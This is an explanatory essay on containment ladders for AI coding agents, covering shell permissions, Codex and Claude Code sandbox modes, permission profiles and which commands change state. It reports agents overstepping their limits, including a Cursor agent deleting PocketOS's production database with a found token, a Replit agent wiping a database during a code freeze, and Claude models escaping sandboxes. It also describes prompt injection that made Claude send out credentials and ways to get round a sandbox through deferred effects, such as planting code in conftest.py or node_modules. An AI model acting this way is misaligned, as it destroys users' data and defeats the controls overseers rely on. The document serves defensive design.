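# Containment ladders for AI coding agents: from unrestricted shell access to sandboxed and read-only operation

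## What shell access gives a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing tool calls in a loop and reading their results. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in the Cursor code editor. Much of their usefulness comes from the shell, a tool that takes a line of text such as `git status` and runs the programs it names. With a shell, an agent can install a library, run a project's tests, read the error message and try again. It can also do anything else its user's account permits, and on a developer's machine those permissions are broad.

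A containment ladder is a series of permission sets for an agent's shell, in which each step allows only part of what the previous step allowed. The widest step is unrestricted execution, where commands run with all the rights of the account that started the agent. A narrower step limits write access to a single project folder, and the narrowest is read-only operation, where the agent may inspect files but not change them. Understanding what the narrower steps remove requires knowing what unrestricted execution allows, which depends mostly on how operating systems start programs.

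### From the model to the kernel

A model produces only text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which requests one action. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model responds with a short structured record that names the tool (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file) and the folder to run it in. At this point nothing has happened on the machine, and the harness could still discard the record.

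If the harness goes ahead, it starts a process, a running program with its own memory and an identity on the system. On Linux, a shell typically runs a command by copying itself with the system call `fork`, then loading the new program into the copy with another, `execve`. A system call is a request from a running program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk and the network hardware. `cat` therefore needs one system call to open the README and others to read it and write out the text. Before opening the file, the kernel compares the process's user and group IDs with the file's owner and permission settings, and either grants access or returns an error. The harness collects the printed text, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin remarks that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls within a single turn of the conversation.

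A process gets those IDs from its parent. According to Arch Linux's *credentials(7)*, a manual page on process identity, a child that fork creates inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and the real IDs stay the same when execve loads a new program. The developer's login session passes its IDs to the terminal, the terminal to the harness, the harness to the shell and the shell to `cat`. Inheritance is practical because compilers start linkers and test runners start workers, and granting rights to each one separately would be unworkable. But the kernel's check does not distinguish a command that a person typed from one that a model proposed. Execve can also change a process's effective ID, which is how `sudo` runs commands with the administrator's rights. An agent on an account that can use `sudo` without a password therefore has control of the whole machine.

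### How far one tool reaches

Other tools in Bolin's listing have narrow jobs, such as updating a task plan or looking up weather alerts for a US state, and their definitions show roughly the worst they can do. The shell tool accepts any command, so it can run every program on the machine and every program the agent can write. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as inherent in the job, because an agent doing test-driven work has to create code and run it to see the result. The guidance also points out that a check inside the harness can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot inspect the child processes that the call then starts. For example, the usual way to run a JavaScript project's tests is `npm test`. The harness receives only those two words, but the command runs whatever the project's configuration file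 lists under `test`, along with anything those scripts start.

The agent can read and change every file that the user's account can, including other projects, private documents, and the scripts that run when the user next opens a terminal. Some of these files hold credentials. NVIDIA mentions API tokens in a project's `.env` file and the folder of SSH keys that give access to other systems. The kernel treats these as ordinary files belonging to the user. The agent can also connect to the public internet and to any internal company service that the machine can reach.

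An agent that can read credentials and connect to the network can also act on remote services, because a service that accepts a token will usually accept it from any program that presents it. An unrestricted shell therefore gives the agent the user's rights on the machine and access to every remote service for which the user's account holds a working credential, a list few developers could give from memory.

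### Unrestricted execution

Codex and Claude Code each have a setting for unrestricted shell access, with a warning in its name. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines Codex's `danger-full-access` mode as running without sandbox restrictions, where a sandbox is an enforced boundary around a process and its children. The mode removes the limits on file and network access. A separate approval policy can still make Codex stop and ask, so "full access" in OpenAI's sense also requires setting that policy to `never`.

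Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag turns off the prompts and safety checks so that tool calls execute immediately. The flag does not remove any outer boundary the user has set up. On a bare laptop, which has no such boundary, the agent can execute commands without restriction. In a disposable container without internet access, it can still run commands freely, but they can affect very little.

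A few checks still apply when the Claude Code flag is on. Rules that forbid particular tools remain in force, and a command that would delete the root of the file system, the home folder or the working folder still triggers a prompt. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. These checks guard against mistakes, but Anthropic warns that the deletion check can miss commands and that it covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, while other programs can delete the same folders. An environment variable can also turn that prompt off. Anthropic says the mode offers no protection against unintended actions and tells users to run it only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines.

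People use unrestricted shell access despite the risks because nothing the agent needs is blocked. An agent that never waits for approval can run overnight, or alongside several others. Package managers, local databases and deployment programs also tend to need files or network access outside the project, and each restriction adds a failure for the agent to diagnose or work around. OpenAI has complained that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes for someone to authorise a web request. OpenAI sells such agents and has an interest in their running freely, but the interruptions are a real problem. Still, neither Codex nor Claude Code gives agents unrestricted access by default. Codex confines writes to the project folder and keeps the network off, according to OpenAI, and interactive Claude Code sessions now normally begin in a mode where a second model reviews actions.

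### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the risks by where the harm begins. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when a user has the agent run a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The company does not expect this risk simply to fade as models improve, because stronger models misread situations less often and make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including through gaps nobody anticipated. External attackers reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network, for instance by planting instructions in a README that the agent will read.

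That last example is a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in material the agent reads. This can happen because the harness appends whatever a command prints to the same prompt that carries the user's request, and the model processes it all as one sequence. Codex labels the items in a prompt with roles, which Bolin says indicate how much weight each should have, but these labels only influence the model's output and do not enforce anything. NVIDIA's list of possible carriers includes malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories and the instruction files that agents load.

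On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Anthropic puts the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1 per cent for single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee by email into launching Claude Code with a prepared prompt. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The low benchmark rate does not apply to this case, because the instructions arrived as the user's own and Anthropic's model-level defences take the user's intent as their reference point. The case also spans categories, since an attacker wrote the prompt and an unsuspecting user launched it.

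For a defender, the agent's access often matters more than the category. Anthropic argues that a credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whichever of the three categories applies. The company therefore splits risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called the blast radius. Anthropic says training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and now such access is routine.

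### The PocketOS deletion

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect a car. The agent's task had concerned only a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it on its own.

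Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway's API an ordinary authenticated request to delete a storage volume. The token had the broadest scope Railway issues, covering everything in the account across every workspace. The API deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it, although the same action in Railway's web dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. The token in the user's files already authorized the deletion, so the agent did not have to bypass any security control.

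Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described PocketOS as having a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered the database, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. In the end, PocketOS and its customers suffered disruption and a good deal of emergency manual work.

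Crane and Railway each had reasons to shift the blame, but they agree that the token was too broad and that a single request ran without confirmation, so that part of the account is reliable. The agent's "confession", which gave Live Science its headline, is much weaker evidence, because a model asked why it did something generates a plausible explanation, not a log of what led to the deletion. Abdelwahab gives no detail on Cursor's approval settings, so the case is evidence about the reach of a user's account and not about any one mode. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports an earlier case from July 2025, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze.

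### Approving actions and limiting what is possible

The two available responses are approval and containment, and most products mix them. With approval, a person or another model decides whether a proposed call may run. Containment uses controls outside the model to limit what the agent can do, whatever it proposes. Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether a call runs, from isolation, which restricts what a running command can access. Approval leaves the agent's access unchanged and relies on the reviewer judging each call correctly. At PocketOS, a reviewer would have had to notice that an opaque volume identifier belonged to production, and people who see many prompts come to read each one less closely. Containment does not require that judgement at the moment of the call. The same request would have failed if the token had been out of the agent's reach or Railway's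 API had been outside the permitted network. Programs the agent starts can also inherit its restrictions, just as they inherit the user's rights. OpenAI notes that in Codex, any git command, package manager or test runner the agent starts stays inside the same sandbox. A boundary also blocks legitimate work that crosses it, but a tight one can replace many approval prompts. Anthropic supplies a reference container configuration so that Claude Code can run in it unattended.

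## The steps of a containment ladder and how they are ordered

Comparing two boundaries requires a definition of "tight". Only some pairs of settings can be ranked by tightness, although products label them "read-only", "workspace" or "full access" as if they all belonged on a single scale.

### When one step is stricter than another

An effect, for this purpose, is one thing a command can do: read a particular file, overwrite it, connect to a particular host, or act with administrator rights. Let E(s) be the set of effects that step s permits. Step t is stricter than step s when E(t) is a proper subset of E(s), written E(t) ⊊ E(s). Everything that t permits, s permits too, and s permits at least one thing more. A containment ladder is a sequence of steps in which each is stricter than the one before:

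E(s₁) ⊋ E(s₂) ⊋ … ⊋ E(sₙ)

With this ordering, moving down a ladder never opens a route to harm that a higher step had closed. For example, to leak a key, a command has to read the key and then reach an outside host. If a step rules out either effect, so does every step below it. The same applies to useful work, so a task that is impossible at one step is impossible at every step below. After a refusal, an agent may try stranger commands than it otherwise would have, but those commands can still do only what the step allows.

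The test applies to a setting's effects, which its label may not describe well. An egress allowlist, for example, lists the network destinations that contained commands may contact. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a manual page for Codex, the list can include a lone asterisk, which matches any public host. A session with that entry has nearly open network access, even though it has an allowlist.

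E(s) is also limited to the shell. Codex's permission settings apply to commands that run on the user's machine, while browser control, connectors to outside apps and MCP servers (programs that supply the model with extra tools) have separate settings. An agent whose shell cannot change any files might still edit a shared document through a connector. To find everything the agent can do, a defender has to add what these other tools permit.

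### Four steps for a coding agent

A practical ladder for a coding agent has four steps. In the table, the workspace is the project folder where the agent is meant to work, and the entries for harm stopped and work lost compare each step with the one in the row above.

| Step | May read | May write | May contact | Main harm stopped | Main work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Whatever the account can read | Whatever the account can write | Any reachable host, including internal services | None | None |
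| Workspace-write with an egress allowlist | The same, except files the user has denied | The workspace and listed temporary folders | Listed destinations | Damage to other projects and to the system; uploads to unlisted hosts | System-wide installation; edits across projects; use of unlisted services |
| Workspace-write, offline | As above | As above | Nothing | Direct uploads to any host; changes to remote services | Downloading libraries; tests that need a remote service |
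| Read-only, offline | As above | Nothing | Nothing | Damage to the project; files planted for later execution | Editing; builds and tests that write files |

From the second row down, commands also have no way to gain administrator rights.

The reading column hardly changes because confining reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on libraries and configuration outside the project. As a result, configuration files holding API keys may stay readable. With an allowlist in place, a command that reads such a key can still send it to any listed destination. Going offline prevents this, but it also stops package managers from fetching missing libraries.

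Write access to the workspace usually has exceptions. Codex, for example, keeps some workspace folders read-only, including `.git`, which stores the project's history and Git settings, and `.codex`, which stores Codex's own configuration. The agent can edit source code without asking each time, but it cannot directly change its own configuration or add a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit.

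An offline agent can still cause deferred effects, changes that do harm only later, when another program reads or runs what the agent wrote. OpenAI gives the example of `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep installed packages. An agent could alter the copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in that folder. Git often ignores the folder, so its list of modified files might not show the change. If the user's editor runs that copy on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox.

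Deferred effects complicate the definition somewhat. Let D(s) be everything that can eventually follow from E(s), including what other programs do with the files the agent leaves behind. Removing an effect from E(s) cannot add anything to D(s), so the four steps keep their order, but the gaps between them can shrink. For example, if an editor with network access runs files from the workspace, then D(s) for the offline workspace step includes network access. The read-only step removes this route because the agent leaves no files behind.

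### One path through 27 configurations

The table forms a single line only because it leaves most configurations out. A boundary has at least three axes, and each has roughly three settings:

- **Files:** commands may write wherever the account can, only in the workspace, or nowhere.
- **Network:** open, limited to an allowlist, or off.
- **Privilege:** commands can obtain administrator rights, have only the user's ordinary rights, or run under a separate account with fewer rights.

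OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three network settings for Codex's older configuration: off, on, and on with traffic forced through a filter. One switch turns on the network and another turns on the filter, which has no effect while the network is off. Codex's strongest sandbox on Windows can also limit privileges by running commands under dedicated accounts with fewer rights than the user's.

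Three axes with three settings each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. Going from the loosest to the tightest takes two moves on each axis, or six in total, so a path that tightens one setting at a time includes seven configurations and leaves out the other 20. There are 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 such paths, because the moves on different axes can be interleaved in any order but the two moves on each axis must stay in sequence.

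One configuration is stricter than another when it is at least as tight on every axis and tighter on at least one. Three axes with three settings each give 27 configurations, which form 351 different pairs. On a single axis, six of the nine ordered pairs of settings have the second at least as tight as the first, so across three axes this holds for 6³ = 216 ordered pairs of configurations. Removing the 27 that pair a configuration with itself leaves 189 pairs in which one configuration is stricter. In the other 162 pairs, or 46 per cent, neither configuration is stricter than the other.

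Two of the unranked configurations are read-only with an open network and workspace-write offline, with the same privilege setting for both. Only the first lets a command connect to an outside host, which can leak data, and only the second lets a command overwrite a source file, which can cause local damage. Neither is therefore stricter than the other.

The name "read-only" is misleading. A read-only shell with an open network would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, because the deletion did not depend on changing a file on the user's disk. An offline shell would have blocked it, even with full access to the workspace.

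A defender can still choose between the two by judging which harm would be worse. Local damage is easy to undo if the project has a recent commit, whereas nobody can take back a leaked file. If the machine holds no secrets and the project has no backup, local damage is the worse harm. Codex's recommendations at launch partly fit this reasoning. Codex recommends workspace-write for a folder under version control and read-only for one without it, probably because Git can restore what an agent breaks. However, such a ranking depends on the machine and the project, and it can't be derived from the sets of effects alone.

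The count of 27 is a simplification. Two allowlists with different entries cannot be ranked against each other. The count also leaves out read access, which can make the order of a seemingly sound ladder wrong. OpenAI's sample profiles include one that can read the whole disk and write nothing, and another that can write in the workspace but read little outside it. Moving from the second to the first would look like a step down to "read-only", but it would let the agent read every private document on the machine. The four steps avoid this by keeping the same files readable at every step below unrestricted execution. Some of the 27 may also not differ in practice, because a command with administrator rights can often remove the file and network limits around it.

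A containment ladder is one path through a partial order, which is an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. The path should suit the agent's job. The four steps remove network access before write access, which suits an agent that changes code. The opposite order may work better for an agent that reviews code. OpenAI suggests a configuration of this sort for code review, with online documentation accessible and the source files read-only.

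### Permission, enforcement and the power to lift a limit

E(s) describes only what a boundary permits, not how strongly it is enforced or who may lift it. These three properties are separate, though people often merge them into one idea of "strictness".

Read-only operation can be set by permission, such as a prompt instruction not to edit files, or by enforcement, such as a kernel rule that rejects every write. Both describe the same restriction, but only the kernel rule prevents edits when the model does not follow its instructions.

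Identical settings can provide different levels of containment on different machines. On macOS, according to OpenAI, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the selected policy. On Linux, the strongest enforcement depends on kernel features, and Codex may have to use a fallback inside a restricted container. On Windows, the fallback sandbox isolates the network less well and cannot enforce some combinations of readable and writable folders. Codex refuses policies that require those combinations.

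GitLab, which hosts code repositories and runs agents on them, chose instead to let the agent run even when its sandbox cannot start, for example because the job lacks the rights to create one. The sandbox is a case of workspace-write with an egress allowlist: agents can write to the working directory and `/tmp`, cannot read the user's SSH keys, and can contact approved domains plus a few that are always open, such as the GitLab server itself. If it fails to start, the log shows a warning but the network policy no longer applies, so a team with a sensible allowlist in its configuration file could have no protection.

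Since version 19.6, GitLab has let the owners of a top-level group, or the administrators of an installation, require such jobs to fail instead, and individual projects cannot override this. But GitLab checks for the sandbox by looking for the sandbox program in the job. A project that supplies its own container image also supplies that program, so GitLab says it cannot guarantee complete isolation for those projects.

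A user, an administrator or another model can have the power to lift a limit. OpenAI lets its employees run Codex in read-only or workspace-write mode but has removed the full-access option, so users cannot turn the boundary off. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This is again workspace-write with an allowlist, but the published configuration makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, which is far broader access than the mode's name suggests. An agent could damage every project a developer keeps there.

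### Codex's modes and profiles

Codex shows the separation most clearly because its sandbox and approval policy are independent settings. The older sandbox setting has three modes: `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`. Codex also has three common approval policies. With `untrusted`, it asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set; with `on-request`, it asks when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary; and with `never`, it doesn't ask. OpenAI notes that `never` works with every sandbox mode.

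The agent's actual reach is the union of E(s) and A, where A is the set of further effects that a reviewer approves during a session. Under `never`, A is empty and the sandbox alone sets the limit, so `never` can belong to the safest combination or the most dangerous one. With `read-only`, which OpenAI lists for automated runs on a build server, Codex can only read files and no reviewer can be persuaded to grant more. With `danger-full-access`, `never` removes the only remaining check, the reviewer's approval. Under `read-only` and `on-request`, the agent starts with the same narrow set of effects but can ask to edit a file or use the network, so its reach depends on the reviewer's answers. A third setting determines whether these requests go to the user or to a reviewing model.

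OpenAI's descriptions have sometimes mixed permissions with approval rules. OpenAI defines the older `read-only` mode as one in which Codex cannot edit files or run commands without approval. Its definition of the newer `:read-only` profile covers only permissions, so commands can run but cannot write.

That profile is part of a scheme OpenAI has been introducing to replace the modes. A permission profile is a named policy that combines file and network rules. The built-in profiles, `:read-only`, `:workspace` and `:danger-full-access`, correspond closely to the older modes. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing profiles as the way users configure the sandbox, though its manual had marked them as a beta feature that might change.

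Users can also write their own profiles. Each file rule gives a path one of three values, `read`, `write` or `deny`. A rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, and where two rules name the same path, `deny` takes precedence over `write`, and `write` over `read`. A user can therefore make the workspace writable, keep one subfolder read-only and block access to every `.env` file. Network rules allow or deny particular domains, and a denial always overrides an allowance.

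A Codex profile that extends another can be stricter than its parent in one way and looser in another, so the two can't always be ranked on a ladder. One of OpenAI's samples extends `:workspace` by hiding `.env` files, which the parent can read, and allowing connections to OpenAI's API, which the parent cannot contact. Codex does not let any profile extend `:danger-full-access`, so a custom policy has to start from a restricted base or from nothing.

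Profiles and the older modes do not combine. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains a `sandbox_mode` line, Codex normally follows the older settings and ignores the chosen profile, so a single line left over from the older setup can keep a new policy from taking effect. Administrators can avoid this by publishing a list of allowed profiles, which makes Codex use the new scheme. Codex then denies any profile missing from that list, including any built-in ones that later versions add.

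### The three tiers in *Code as Agent Harness*

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of research on coding agents, describe a ladder with three tiers. The read-only tier covers browsing a repository, searching it and analysing logs. The sandbox-edit tier adds local changes, test runs and temporary installation of dependencies, all inside an isolated workspace. The full-access tier covers network access, credentials, deployment, publishing packages, destructive file operations and changes to Git history. The tiers are a design proposal, and they line up with the other schemes only roughly:

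| Step | Codex's older modes | Codex's profiles | Tiers of Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | `danger-full-access` | `:danger-full-access` | Full-access, with human approval |
| Workspace-write with an egress allowlist | `workspace-write`, network on and filtered | A custom profile with domain rules | No equivalent |
| Workspace-write, offline | `workspace-write` | `:workspace` | Sandbox-edit |
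| Read-only, offline | `read-only` | `:read-only` | Read-only |

The largest difference is in the top tier, full access. Fu and colleagues hold that a person must approve actions in this tier because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. In Codex, a user can combine full access with any approval policy, including none. Two teams could therefore both say their agent has "full access" when only one of them requires a person to approve its actions.

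The tiers also sort actions by kind, but an operating system can only partly enforce this. Running tests belongs to the middle tier and destructive file operations to the top one, yet a test is a program, and a program that can write in the workspace can usually delete files there too. A sandbox can separate the two tiers by location, allowing deletions inside the workspace and blocking them elsewhere. Changes to Git history are easier to restrict because the history is stored in one folder. Codex makes `.git` read-only, which blocks ordinary commits inside the sandbox as well as the planting of hooks.

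Installing dependencies is harder to fit into the scheme. Fu and colleagues put it in the middle tier and network access in the top tier, yet a package manager normally has to download what it installs. Adding a step with an allowlist that names only the package registry would resolve this. Codex's cloud service avoids the problem by installing the specified dependencies in a set-up phase that has network access. It then removes any configured secrets and starts the agent offline, unless the user has enabled internet access.

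## Which calls change state

Every step below unrestricted execution forbids some changes, so the designer of a ladder has to know which tool calls make those changes. A command's name doesn't reliably show whether it changes state. `find` searches for files and `sort` sorts lines, but either can destroy a file if the agent adds one option.

### A definition by effects

A state-changing call is a tool call that leaves something different on the machine or on a remote service, such as a file, a running process, a setting or a remote record. `cat README.md` changes none of these. A call that starts a web server in the background changes state even if it alters no file, because it leaves an extra process running.

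Let x be the state of the machine and of the services it can reach. Let T(c, e, x) be the state after call c has run in environment e, meaning the working folder and the environment variables that the harness passes along. The call has changed state if

T(c, e, x) ≠ x

Strictly, the test for whether a call changed state compares the state after the call with the state that would have existed at the same moment without it, because clocks advance and other programs write files while the call runs.

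Whether a call changes state depends on its arguments, the environment and the current state. `find . -name '*.tmp'` lists temporary files, but adding `-delete` at the end removes them. The test runner pytest loads any plugins listed in the environment variable `PYTEST_PLUGINS`, according to its manual page *Writing plugins*, so two calls with identical text can run different code. `mkdir -p build` creates the folder `build` if it doesn't exist and does nothing if it does.

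A defender usually needs to know whether a call could change state, not just whether it did so on one occasion. Call c can change state if T(c, e, x) ≠ x for at least one e and x that the agent could encounter. The agent can create many of these states itself, for instance by editing a configuration file before running the program that reads it.

The current state also determines how bad a change is. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, a benchmark of coding agents in realistic project folders, give the example of a database reset, which is routine in development and catastrophic in production. They ran 13 models on 716 tasks and judged each run from the commands, the outputs and the recorded differences in the workspace. Some tasks hid malicious instructions in project files, while others offered a risky shortcut or put a warning in a README that the agent had to find. The best model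 completed only 31 per cent of the tasks safely. Because the tasks revolve around hazards, this figure does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, and the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have since had successors. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the model's own judgement of whether a call is harmless in the circumstances.

Comparing the state before and after a call also misses whatever happens in between. A call that stops a database and restarts it a minute later can leave the state unchanged, even though customers lost service for that minute. A permission set can still cover this case by forbidding stopping the database, whether or not a restart follows.

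### Hard cases

`find` is the standard search tool on Unix-like systems, and most Linux machines have the GNU project's version. With `-delete`, it removes what it finds. GNU warns that `find` evaluates its command line as an expression, so putting `-delete` first makes it try to delete everything below the starting folder, whatever conditions follow. A check that only looks for `-delete` would detect the change but not its extent. Previewing the matches can also mislead, because `-delete` automatically turns on `-depth`, which disables `-prune`, the usual way to skip a folder. A preview without `-depth` can therefore list fewer files than the real run would try to delete. `find` can also write its results to a named file with `-fprint`, or run another program on every match with `-execdir`, in which case the effects depend on that program.

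`sort` normally prints its result and leaves its input unchanged. With `-o`, it writes the result to a named file, which may be the input file itself (Haertel and Eggert, *sort(1)*, 2026). Sorting in place usually works because `sort` reads all its input before it opens the output file, but Eggert (2016) added a note to the manual that a crash at the wrong moment can lose the data. Another option makes `sort` compress its temporary files with a program the caller chooses, so a `sort` call can also run arbitrary code.

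The shell sometimes changes a file before the program starts. In `sort notes.txt > notes.txt`, the `>` sends the output to a file. According to GNU's manual for Bash, a widely used shell, Bash sets up such redirections before it runs the command and empties the target file if it already exists. `sort` then reads an empty file, and the notes are lost. `sort -o notes.txt notes.txt` looks similar but would have sorted them. Bash's `noclobber` setting stops `>` from overwriting an existing regular file, but `>|` overrides the setting. Bash also expands variables in the target's name first, so the text of a call may not show which file it will overwrite. It treats some special file names as network addresses, so a redirection can also open a network connection.

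A test run executes the project's code, so it can change state even though it looks like an inspection. Before running any tests, pytest loads files named `conftest.py` from the test folders and their parent folders. These files contain ordinary Python and can do anything the process has permission to do. pytest's *How to re-run failed tests and maintain state between test runs* also describes a plugin, on by default, that keeps a `.pytest_cache` folder with the names of the tests and a list of those that failed. Even a run in which every test passes therefore usually changes the workspace.

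Installing a package writes files, but it is harder to know whose code will run during the installation. npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, long ran scripts supplied by the packages it was installing. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists these as `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts, and adds that npm also started a build for some packages that contained native code but had no install script. Version 12, which became generally available in July 2026 according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), skips these scripts and builds unless the user has allowed them. Whether `npm install` runs a package's code therefore depends on the npm version and on what the user has allowed.

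Under the new default, npm keeps the list of packages allowed to run install scripts in the `allowScripts` field of `package.json`, which an agent with write access to the workspace can normally edit. Even when npm skips a package's install scripts, it still installs the rest of the package, and that code runs as soon as a test or the application loads it.

Besides running hooks, Git can start other programs named in its settings. For example, a user can configure `git diff`, which shows differences between versions, to run an external comparison tool. An agent that calls `git diff` then starts a program that the call doesn't name. Making `.git` read-only stops the agent from adding such settings there, but existing settings there and any in the user's home folder still apply.

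A web request can change data on a remote server without changing anything on the local machine. A comparison of the user's disk before and after the PocketOS deletion, for example, would have found nothing missing. By convention, a GET request only reads a record and a DELETE request removes one, but the server's code determines what each request does. Some services accept both reads and changes as POST requests to a single address, so only the body of the request distinguishes them.

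### The PaSh classification

Given these cases, a list of every standard command and its effects would help. The PaSh project has made something close to one for a different purpose, which is to speed up shell scripts by splitting their work into parallel parts. This is safe only for commands that do not interfere with anything outside their own input and output. *PaSh* (Vasilakis, Kallas and colleagues, 2020; presented at EuroSys 2021) classifies the commands in GNU Coreutils, the basic toolset on most Linux systems, and POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems.

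| Class | Examples | GNU Coreutils | POSIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless | `tr`, `cat`, `grep` | 13 (12.5%) | 19 (12.7%) |
| Parallelizable pure | `sort`, `wc`, `head` | 17 (16.3%) | 13 (8.7%) |
| Non-parallelizable pure | `sha1sum` | 13 (12.5%) | 11 (7.3%) |
| Side-effectful | `env`, `cp`, `whoami` | 61 (58.6%) | 105 (70.4%) |

A stateless command processes each line of input separately. A pure command always produces the same output from the same input but has to keep information from one line to the next, such as the running count in `wc`, which counts lines and words. A side-effectful command interacts with the rest of the system, for example through files, environment variables or the network.

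The side-effectful class, which makes up 70 per cent of POSIX commands, includes some that do not change state. Commands that take no input are in this class because they have nothing to parallelise, and many of them only report information. For example, `whoami` prints the user's name and `uname` prints the name of the operating system. Conversely, `sort` counts as pure even though it can overwrite a file with `-o`. The figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of commands that can change state.

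PaSh's method is more useful to a defender than its totals. Vasilakis and colleagues note that a command's options can change its class, and PaSh stores the rules for this in short annotations. PaSh's *Parallelizability Classes Study & Annotation Language* classifies `cut`, which extracts columns from text, as stateless by default but puts it in a stricter class when particular options appear. It always classifies `chmod`, which changes file permissions, as side-effectful. The project has annotated about 60 popular commands, at an average of 14 lines each. A list of state-changing calls could take the same form, with a default class for each command and exceptions for particular options.

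PaSh assumes the most conservative class for the few commands whose behaviour is not fully understood. That default also suits containment, since much of what an agent runs is project scripts and newly written programs that no study has covered. But PaSh's annotations describe only a command and its arguments. The same `pytest` command can be safe in a trustworthy repository and harmful in a hostile one because of files that the annotation doesn't mention. Finding the effects of those files requires observing what programs do when they run.

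### Four distinctions

State-changing calls differ in where the change happens, when it does harm, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone wanted it.

A local change affects the machine the agent runs on, and a remote change affects a service elsewhere. `mkdir build` is local, while the PocketOS deletion was remote, so file rules could not have stopped it. Disk snapshots also cover only local changes, so restoring one brings back a lost folder but not a record on someone else's server.

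Changes can also be immediate or deferred. Deleting a source file causes an immediate loss. Adding a harmful line to `conftest.py` has no effect until someone runs the tests, and that may be the developer the next morning, in an ordinary terminal with full rights and no sandbox. The altered copy of Prettier also has a deferred effect, as does an extra entry in npm's `allowScripts` field, a one-line change that lets a stranger's script run at a later installation.

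Comparing files before and after the call will show the edit to `conftest.py`, but it will look like any other edit to the source. To cover deferred effects, a defender has to identify which files within the agent's reach other programs will later run or obey. These include build files, test configuration, package manifests, editor settings and hooks. Such files can also be used to attack the agent. In some of the tasks that Hu and colleagues built, the trap was an instruction planted in a build file before the agent started work.

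Whether a change can be undone depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. A recent commit makes an edit easy to undo, and at Railway the same deletion had a grace period in the dashboard but none in the API. Hu and colleagues mention that an agent might run `chmod -R 777` to get past a permission error, which gives every account on the machine full access to a folder and everything in it. A second `chmod` can tighten the permissions again, but restoring the original ones requires a record of them for each file.

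According to PaSh's *The study has evolved over time*, an early version of the study separated commands with irreversible effects on the outside world from those that dealt with files or environment variables. A system can let a reversible operation run and roll it back if it conflicts with another, but it has to control an irreversible one before it starts. Likewise, backups may be enough to protect source code under version control, but an agent's payments and emails need to be blocked or approved before they are sent.

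An intended change is one the call is meant to make, and an incidental change is a by-product. When an agent fixes a bug, the new line of code is intended. The `.pytest_cache` folder that appears when the agent tests the fix is incidental, as are most logs and lock files. A lock file is a temporary marker that keeps two programs from writing the same data at once.

Where and when a change happens matter most when drawing a boundary, because they determine which control can stop it. Whether the change can be undone helps decide how much lost work to accept for that control. Intention matters least for safety, because the kernel receives the same request to write a file whatever the purpose, and an accidental deletion loses as much as a deliberate one. But a boundary that ignores the difference between intended and incidental changes will block a lot of harmless work.

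### The cost of a strict definition

Under the definition as it stands, nearly every useful call changes state. `sort` may write temporary files to `/tmp` for large inputs. Even `git status`, which reports changes in a project, may briefly create a lock file and rewrite Git's index (its record of tracked files) to speed up later commands. Fetching a web page with a plain GET request usually adds a line to the server's log.

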